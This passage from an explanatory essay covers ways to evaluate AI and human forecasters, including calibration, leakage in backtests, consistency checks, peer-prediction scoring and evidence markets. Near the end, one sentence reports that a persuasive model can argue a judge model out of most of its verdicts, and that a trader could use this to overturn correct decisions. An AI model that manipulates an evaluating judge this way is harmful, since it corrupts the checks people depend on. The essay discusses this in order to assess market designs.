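If traffic doesn't fall by 10 per cent, the 70 per cent forecast may still have been a good one, because events with that probability fail to happen three times in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 per cent.

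The council can check the system's calibration over many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration overall can hide bias on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

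A well-calibrated forecaster can also be nearly useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question for each on whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 becomes pope. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 per cent to the rest. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her favourites won instead of one in ten, but her forecasts are more informative. The Brier score reflects this, averaging 0.0085 for her and 0.0099 for the first forecaster, where lower is better.

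It can do so because it combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. After grouping forecasts of similar size, an evaluator can split the average score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how much the frequency of events differs between groups. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened, and is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report this split in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* for models that forecast 1,499 questions, about 29 per cent of which resolved "yes". GPT-5 scored 0.018 (calibration error) − 0.076 (discrimination) + 0.207 (uncertainty) = 0.149. The smaller GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error but less discrimination, and scored 0.015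 − 0.067 + 0.207 = 0.155.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. Someone who always gives the correct base rate averages 0.25 on events that happen half the time but 0.0475 on events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster with a score of 0.10 may therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the questions she answered.

### How many questions a comparison needs

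Bosse and colleagues note that telling a good forecast of 70 per cent from a poor one of 60 per cent takes many questions. Suppose one forecaster always says 70 per cent, another always says 60, and the true probability is 70 per cent. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01. On any one question, the better forecaster leads by 0.07 if the event happens and trails by 0.13 if it doesn't, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09, roughly nine times the expected difference.

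With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.1/√n. For a 95 per cent interval around a difference of 0.01 to exclude zero, n must be at least

(1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384

Even with 384 questions, the council would identify the better forecaster only about half the time, because luck is as likely to make the observed difference smaller than 0.01 as larger. The council would need about 785 questions to identify the better forecaster four times in five.

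These figures are for independent questions, but events often move together. A recession would cut traffic in every city at once. If questions came in groups of ten and the score differences within a group had a correlation of 0.2 (invented figures), the variance of the average would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The council would then need about 1,075 questions instead of 384.

Correlation also makes past mistakes harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts treat this as one large error instead of many, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly for AI.

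When events are correlated, a gambler can also beat an honest forecaster in a contest. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden toss sets the probability of heads at either 2/3 or 1/3 for every coin in a long series. The honest forecast for each coin is 1/2, which gets a logarithmic score of −0.69 per coin. Someone who says 2/3 throughout averages −0.64 if the probability is 2/3 and −0.87 if it is 1/3. Her expected score is about −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's, so the rule is still proper. But if a rival says 1/3 throughout, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win any long contest, and the honest forecaster will come second.

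Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who did this, choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the chance that each was correct. If the council chooses the system that topped last year's leaderboard, it may be choosing one whose risky forecasts happened to succeed. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since risky forecasts are unlikely to succeed in all of them.

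### Leakage in tests on past events

A forecast can take a year to resolve, so researchers often test models on past events, giving them only information from before a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues show how hard it is to keep later information out.

Sometimes the choice of questions gives the answer away. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher gives this question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the researcher could know the answer only if it was "no". A model can use the fact that it is being tested in 2025 to infer "no" without considering her health. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one earlier dataset and at least 10 per cent in another.

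Search engines are another source of leaks. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. The date became associated with American politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Even a page that really dates from 2019 can leak information if the search engine ranks it highly because of later events.

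A model's training data may also extend past the cutoff its developer states. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and when asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, it answered that it wasn't aware of one. When the instructions gave the cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues can't be sure this was a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model may have guessed the day.

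Questions that researchers write from old news reports can also reveal their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions and gave it no news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

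A developer who reports superhuman forecasting of past events has to rule out these leaks, and the simplest way is to use questions that nobody can answer yet. Paleka and colleagues don't prove that the leaks produced any particular claim of superhuman forecasting.

### From test questions to real use

A model can do well on unresolved questions by copying human forecasts and still be little help to the council. Many test questions come from sites where people publish their own forecasts. On one of these, Manifold, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that repeats the market's probability will match human forecasters on that question, but it would have nothing to copy for the council's congestion charge.

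The test questions may also differ from the ones users care about. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually adds new questions. Half came from a single database of armed conflicts and were written from two templates. One example is whether a country would have more events of a given type over 30 days than its recent average. Skill at extrapolating these counts may not carry over to forecasting the effects of a new policy that has not been tried locally.

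### Writing and resolving questions automatically

A comparison may need hundreds of varied questions, so Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system in which AI agents write and resolve them. In the autumn of 2025, the agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company analyses. Other agents graded the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could find the answer. 1,499 questions remained after this filter and the removal of duplicates.

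In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, handled the questions on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. Four of the automatic resolutions were wrong, two because they gave the wrong answer and two because the question should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 9.8.

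The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection and two because the named sources never published the figures. This gives an estimated annulment rate of 3.9 per cent, compared with a historical rate of about 8 per cent at Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. The interval around the estimate, 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, includes the Metaculus rate, so the sample is too small to show that the automatically generated questions are better. Outside forecasters read 149 questions before the outcomes were known and rated 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting.

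The agents had the most trouble showing that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list under certain executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on search results, and a lack of news about a bureaucratic act doesn't show that it didn't happen. Agreement between three copies of one model gives little protection against this kind of error. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions.

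Stronger models mostly scored better, with Brier scores from 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro. Always answering 29 per cent would have scored about 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro came out after the research stage, so it made its forecasts later, using GPT-5's October research and instructions that gave a false date. Its result is therefore partly a test on past events and carries some risk of leakage.

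### From Tetlock's tournaments to AI forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to establish scored forecasting as a test of expertise. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored forecasts that 284 experts made about politics and economics over about two decades and found that, on average, they failed to beat simple rules such as extending recent trends. He and Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. They identified a small group of unusually accurate volunteers, whom they called superforecasters.

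Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues. In it, the best forecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Superforecasters don't always beat specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts from a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, which had 169 participants. It found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. With so few questions, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

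The same institute runs ForecastBench, which Tetlock helped to create. Half of the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, generated from series such as share prices and temperatures, and the other half are "market" questions from forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, it ranked above their median forecast, the first time an AI system had done so. The overall comparison had a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, since equally accurate forecasters would often show a gap that large.

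Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, but here they worked largely alone and made few updates. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

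Good Judgment also suspects copying, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examines possible copying more closely using ForecastBench's public data. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due and scores them against the price on the due date. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

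That is a demanding standard, since the due-date price reflects ten more days of news. But many entries didn't match the older price. ForecastBench's scale gives 50 to a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent and 100 to one with perfect foresight. Its own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while a forecaster who simply submitted the price would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both seem to have added information that the price lacked. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

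Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from bots (AI forecasting programs) so that the bots can't copy them. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season, where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the professionals did better. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects the results for the first four seasons, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports the latest.

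| Season | Bot team's score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 (inferred from a p-value of 0.935) |

The gain between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the questions differed between the two periods. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might pass its professionals by mid-2027. The further change in the summer could easily be due to chance. If the true gap were 0.26 points, as measured in the summer, confirming it would take nearly 600 times as many questions.

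People still did better than bots when compared individually instead of in teams. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Metaculus considers these rankings less reliable than the team result, because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck will put one of them in the wrong place.

In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system, which beat four start-ups with more than $15 million in funding between them. The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. It also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which favours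 a program that can revise its forecasts at any hour.

A single contest is weak evidence about the average skill of people and machines, especially when many bots enter and only one needs to win. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares the recent cup results to exhibition matches but says that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. Results from the more stringent Metaculus tournaments also suggest this.

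This evidence comes mainly from short-term questions. The cup covers about four months, the spring tournament's questions resolved between January and May, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved ForecastBench questions skew towards the shortest periods. The council wants a forecast for a whole year about a policy its city has never tried. It could start to build a more relevant record by asking the system to forecast next month's traffic on each main road and scoring the forecasts against the actual counts, although a rail strike would raise all those counts together, so the scores would not be independent.

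## Scoring forecasts whose outcome is late or never known

The council can score forecasts of next month's traffic, but some of its other questions will be answered too late to be useful, or never. It wants to know whether the congestion charge will still be in force in 2046, and how much traffic would have fallen without the charge, which nobody can observe. A proper scoring rule needs an outcome, so it can't score answers to the first question until 2046 and can never score answers to the second.

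An evaluator can still compare a forecast with something available now, such as the forecaster's other answers, other people's forecasts, a body of evidence or an earlier event. A wrong forecast can match any of these, so the evaluator needs to know how each comparison can mislead.

### Consistency checks

Suppose the AI system gives a probability of 0.6 that the charge will be in force in 2046. In a separate conversation, the council asks whether the charge will have gone by then, and the system answers 0.5 (both figures are invented). The two probabilities add up to more than 1, so anyone can tell before 2046 that at least one of them is wrong. If the system had to bet at these probabilities, someone could sell it one bet for 60p that pays £1 if the charge survives, and another for 50p that pays £1 if the charge has gone. The seller would collect £1.10, pay out £1 whatever happened, and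 keep 10p.

A consistency check looks for contradictions like this one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a system that generates logically related questions, puts each to a model separately, and measures how badly the answers clash. Their main measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee herself against a market maker that adjusts its prices as she trades. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns her ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the council's example, her best plan is to move the first price from 0.60 to about 0.55 and the second from 0.50 to about 0.45, which earns about 0.01 either way. In general, if a model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

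−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

A pair of answers fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but their profit is about 0.06 because contradictions near certainty count for more in this measure.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, with and without written reasoning, on ten consistency checks. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles and had already resolved, so each model also had a Brier score. The table gives the correlation across models between inconsistency and Brier score. A positive figure means the less consistent models tended to make worse forecasts.

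| Check | What it requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
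| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
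| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks were the most useful on both sets of questions. The negation check is the easiest to explain to a councillor, but on news questions, better scores on it went with worse forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that consistency may partly reflect general ability. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, not far below the figures for all ten checks combined. An alternative measure of inconsistency, based on how far the answers stray from what random sampling would produce, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The checks therefore probably provide some information that a general exam doesn't, but versions of eight models are a small sample for estimating a correlation.

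The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more accurate by making it more consistent, replacing its answers with the prices at which the trader would leave them. The model became more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably improve. The council's example suggests this is because the gain from consistency is small. Replacing 0.60 and 0.50 with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.005 whether or not the charge survives. That is only 0.0025 per question, a quarter of the difference that took 384 questions to detect in the earlier example.

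Passing the checks is also possible without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the rules in the table, it passes the consequence, and–or, and, and or checks too. It fails the remaining three, for instance because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A forecaster with a complete but mistaken picture of the world passes all ten. Suppose two systems divide up the possibilities for 2046 like this (invented figures):

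| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Charge in force, traffic lower than today | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Charge in force, traffic not lower | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Charge gone, traffic lower than today | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Charge gone, traffic not lower | 0.30 | 0.60 |

System X gives the charge a 60 per cent chance of survival and system Y gives it 10 per cent, yet each system's answers will be consistent with one another if it derives them from its column. Any four non-negative numbers that add up to 1 would also produce consistent answers. If the charge does survive, a system that gave survival a probability of 0.9 and non-survival a probability of 0.2 will have been far closer to the truth than system Y, even though its two answers contradict each other.

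The checks are valid only if the questions are related in the way the evaluator thinks. If the council has suspended the charge because of roadworks on the day the questions resolve, the answer could be "no" both to whether the charge is in force and to whether it is gone, so probabilities adding up to less than 1 would be reasonable. Paleka and colleagues had a model screen the generated questions for such gaps.

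Consistency checks are an easy way for the council to find reasons to distrust a model's forecasts, though a perfect record would be much weaker evidence that the forecasts are sound. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues considered one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on platform questions. A council that saw this result would be right to doubt the model's forecast for 2046.

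### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction compares a person's report with other people's reports. The simplest version pays people for giving the same answer as someone else, which tempts anyone who suspects that she is in a minority to hide her view. Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain it, each person answers a multiple-choice question and also estimates what percentage of people will choose each answer. The score for an answer is

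ln(actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose the council asks residents whether they would still drive into the centre if it cost £10, and 30 per cent answer "yes" although the average prediction was 20 per cent (invented figures). "Yes" is then surprisingly common and earns ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the average prediction for "no" was 80 per cent, "no" earns ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13, even though most people chose it.

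The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose residents think the city is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In a car city, 60 per cent would keep driving, and in a bus city, only 20 per cent would. Someone who would keep driving then puts the probability of a car city at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 and predicts that 50 per cent will answer "yes". Someone who would stop puts it at one-third and predicts 33 per cent. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

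| | Car city | Bus city |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering "yes" | 60% | 20% |
| Score for "yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for "no" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

A resident who would keep driving expects a score of 0.75 × 0.34 + 0.25 × (−0.59) ≈ 0.11 from answering "yes" and about −0.19 from answering "no". A resident who would stop driving expects about 0.05 from "no" and −0.28 from "yes". Both do best by telling the truth, as long as others do too. An honest driver who turns out to live in a bus city still scores −0.59, so a low score doesn't prove that a resident lied.

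Weaver and Prelec tested the method on questions where they could detect false answers. They gave 133 people a list of 72 names and terms, a third of which didn't exist, and asked which ones they recognised. In one condition, the people with the highest truth-serum scores won $25, while in the control condition the same prize went to people chosen at random. Some participants in each condition also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. People paid by truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the nonexistent items and about as many of the real ones. The effect was larger when the 10-cent payment gave people a reason to exaggerate.

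Participants read in the instructions that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had published the method in *Science*, so some of them may have been responding to its reputation. But in another experiment people received the payments with no explanation, and they still claimed fewer nonexistent items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the scores themselves.

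The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that all respondents start from the same beliefs and update them perfectly, so that those who give the same answer also make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec admit that no real survey is likely to meet these conditions. Honesty is also only one of several stable patterns of behaviour.

A more basic limit is that the truth serum rewards frank answers, which can still be wrong. Suppose the council uses it to ask 50 transport engineers whether the charge reduced traffic compared with what would have happened anyway. If all 50 learned the same mistaken model of how drivers behave, they will frankly give the same wrong answer. The method was designed for questions about respondents' own opinions, tastes and habits, which they know best, but engineers have no such direct knowledge of what traffic would have been without the charge.

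### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) addresses factual questions directly by asking forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. The council could recruit two teams of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and ask each how much traffic would have fallen without the charge. It would then penalise each forecaster by the squared distance between her answer and the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the truth is the natural answer for both to converge on.

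In their first study, Karger and colleagues used questions that would resolve, so they could check the forecasts' accuracy. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that predicting other people's forecasts doesn't make skilled forecasters careless or push them towards a convenient round number.

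It is weaker evidence about questions that never resolve. Write each team's median as the truth, plus a bias that both teams share, plus an error of its own:

first team = truth + shared bias + first team's error

second team = truth + shared bias + second team's error

When the evaluator subtracts one team's answer from the other's, the truth and the shared bias cancel, and only the teams' separate errors affect the score. In an invented example, traffic would have fallen by 2 per cent, but both teams answer 8 per cent because they relied on the same study of another city. Both receive a perfect score.

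A forecaster who notices the mistake has a reason to repeat it. If she believes that the answer is 2 per cent but expects the other team's median to be 8, she expects a penalty of (8 − 2)² = 36 points for answering 2 and no penalty for answering 8. Proper scoring against real outcomes would have given her a reason to answer 2.

Skilled forecasters have had many chances to discover the biases they share on questions that resolve within months, which may partly explain the first study's results. Nobody has had such feedback on forecasts for 2046. Even regular feedback may not be enough, since leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. The council could reduce the risk of shared biases by choosing teams that learned from different sources, such as a team of economists and a team of traffic engineers. Two teams of AI systems trained on much the same text would be a poor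 choice, because they are likely to share biases.

### Self-resolving markets

In reciprocal scoring, neither team needs to know more than the other. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring people against someone who does. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how far she improved on the forecast just before hers, using the final forecast as the answer. If the previous forecast was p, hers is q and the final one is r, she receives

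r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the market's probability that the charge reduced traffic is 0.5, and she raises it to 0.7. She gains about 0.17 if the market ends at 0.8 and loses about 0.17 if it ends at 0.4.

This payment is highest, on average, when q equals the final forecast she expects. If everyone reports honestly, the final forecaster will know everything she knows and more. She can't expect the extra information to raise or lower the forecast on average, because if she did, she would already have changed her mind. For example, she may think there is a two-thirds chance that later evidence will raise the final forecast to 0.85 and a one-third chance that it will lower it to 0.4. Her expectation is then 2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is what she believes now.

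However, later forecasters see her report and react to it. Two forecasts that agree score better when both are close to certainty, so she might exaggerate to push the final forecast towards an extreme. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that her influence shrinks as more people with independent information come after her. Suppose each forecaster has one private clue that points to "yes" or "no" and is right 70 per cent of the time. By their formula, six later forecasters are enough to make honesty her best choice. With finer-grained clues she could gain from smaller lies, and each time the smallest difference in strength between two clues halves, about 16 more people are needed, other things being equal.

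The flat fee therefore goes to the people who have too few successors. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, because the market ends at random. If the council wanted about 100 forecasters and needed six successors for each, it would give the market a 1 per cent chance of ending after each forecast. Each forecaster would then have a 94 per cent chance (0.99⁶) of being paid by score, which would give her a reason to think carefully.

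Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate from it. In another equilibrium, everyone repeats the opening forecast. Nobody improves on it, so everyone who is scored receives zero, which is less than honest forecasters can expect. In a third, everyone swaps "yes" and "no", though Srinivasan and colleagues consider this implausible.

The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their clues are independent given the true answer. The second assumption fails whenever people have read the same thing. Suppose a consultant's report moves the first forecaster from 0.5 to 0.7. The next four have read only that report, but each treats the earlier forecasts as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by another 7/3. After five forecasters the market stands at 0.986 because of one report, and if it stays there, the forecasters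 are paid for moving it there.

So far, the case for Srinivasan and colleagues' market is mathematical. They say the most important next step is to test it on real people, and that experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

### Markets that resolve on evidence

A self-resolving market produces a number but no explanation for it. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying people for evidence as well as forecasts, and using the evidence to resolve the market. Once the market has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, it calculates what share of them supports each option. It then picks the winner by a lottery in which options with more support are more likely to win.

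Their main example is a comparison of AI models. Suppose the council wants to know which of two systems is better at answering transport questions. Each piece of evidence is a question with a known answer, and a system gets support from every question it answers correctly. Out of 100 questions, system X gets 80 right and system Y gets 60 (invented figures). The chance of drawing X is

e^(0.8/τ) / (e^(0.8/τ) + e^(0.6/τ))

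where τ sets how much the lottery favours the leader. With τ = 0.1, X wins 88 per cent of the time. With τ = 1, it wins only 55 per cent of the time.

Hossain and colleagues use a lottery because traders could otherwise profit by holding back evidence that hurts their bets. They prove that a trader who withholds evidence can shift the probabilities, summed over all options, by at most her share of the total evidence divided by τ. If she holds 20 of the 100 questions, the limit is 0.2 when τ = 1, or 10 percentage points for each of the two systems. When τ = 0.1, the limit is 2, which is the most the probabilities could shift anyway. If a few traders hold much of the evidence, the lottery must therefore either be open to manipulation by them or barely depend on the evidence. Hossain and colleagues reply that the council could ignore the draw and read the collected evidence directly, as long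 as people have a reason to submit everything they hold.

Contributors earn most when the market is undecided, because the payment for a given piece of evidence is proportional to the forecast's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0.69 when the forecast is 50 per cent and 0.20 when it is 95 per cent. Someone who doesn't want to gamble can submit evidence without changing the forecast and never lose money.

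The lottery counts every accepted piece equally. That is reasonable for exam questions, but Hossain and colleagues also suggest using the market for questions such as whether a policy works. If ten weak studies found that a congestion charge reduced traffic and one careful study found that it didn't, the weak studies would get ten-elevenths of the weight. The market would also contain only evidence that people chose to look for.

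Hossain and colleagues assign a judge model to check that the evidence is relevant, correct and new, though they admit that this model "remains a centralized point of failure". A trader who disagrees with its decision can stake money and submit a written counter-argument, and the same model then decides again. They expect only traders who know of a real error to take that risk. But *Jagged Judges* found that another model can argue a judge out of most of its verdicts. A trader with a persuasive AI system and a large bet might therefore find it worth paying to dispute a correct decision. No one has tested the design experimentally yet, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

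### Near-term indicators and decomposition

The council could instead replace its distant question with one that resolves sooner. Suppose it wants to know whether traffic in 2046 will be at least 10 per cent below today's, and uses the first year's traffic as an indicator. The system gives a 70 per cent chance of a 10 per cent fall in the first year. It puts the chance of success in 2046 at 60 per cent if that happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't (all figures invented). Its forecast for 2046 should then be

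0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

This is the expected-evidence rule from the table of consistency checks. After one year, the council can score the 70 per cent forecast and update the long-term forecast to 60 or 20 per cent, depending on the outcome.

An indicator is only useful if the long-term forecast depends on it. Before the first year's count, the expected Brier score of the long-term forecast is 0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.250. Learning the count reduces it, on average, by

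0.7 × 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.034

If the system is right about the connection, the first year's count would remove about 13 per cent of the uncertainty about 2046. If the system had given 45 and 40 per cent instead of 60 and 20, the reduction would have been 0.0005, and the count would have been almost no help in predicting 2046.

Good indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give this as one reason forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to studying risks to humanity. They suggest having forecasters predict one another's judgements of how informative a question is, which extends reciprocal scoring from answers to the choice of questions. They acknowledge that the gains may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead, but argue that even this would be very valuable when many lives are at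 stake.

The weakness is that the first year's count doesn't test the connection between the early question and the late one. Another system might agree on the 70 per cent but think that a good first year makes no difference to 2046, and both systems would receive the same score after a year. Similarly, if two groups of forecasters are equally accurate on early questions, as superforecasters and subject experts were in the tournament on risks to humanity, the council can't use those questions to choose between the groups' views of the distant future.

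An indicator can also stop predicting the later outcome after the council has chosen it. Drivers may avoid the centre for a year, then drift back as they get used to paying. The council may also distort the first year's count if its reputation depends on it, for example by scheduling roadworks that keep cars away during the months being counted.

Decomposition splits a distant question into steps that forecasters can consider separately. To be in force in 2046, the charge has to survive several elections. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each of the next two. Its chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 only if the elections are independent. But if the charge survives the first, some of its opponents will probably have come to accept it. If its chance at the second is then 90 per cent, its chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

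Small errors at each step also compound. If one forecaster gives each of four steps a 90 per cent chance and another gives each 80 per cent, their overall forecasts are 66 and 41 per cent, so a 10-point disagreement at each step becomes a 25-point disagreement overall. Breaking up the question still shows the council where two forecasters disagree, and the forecast for the earliest step will soon be scored against the actual outcome.

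### Outcomes defined by a panel's agreement

Some events, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), have no agreed sign that they have happened. AGI is roughly an AI system as capable as people across most intellectual work. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a question that defined AGI's arrival as most of the panellists agreeing that it exists. The question can therefore be resolved without an agreed definition of AGI.

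It also changes what the forecast is about. A forecaster has to consider whether AGI will exist and whether the panel will recognise it:

P(panel agrees) = P(AGI) × P(panel agrees given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(panel agrees given no AGI)

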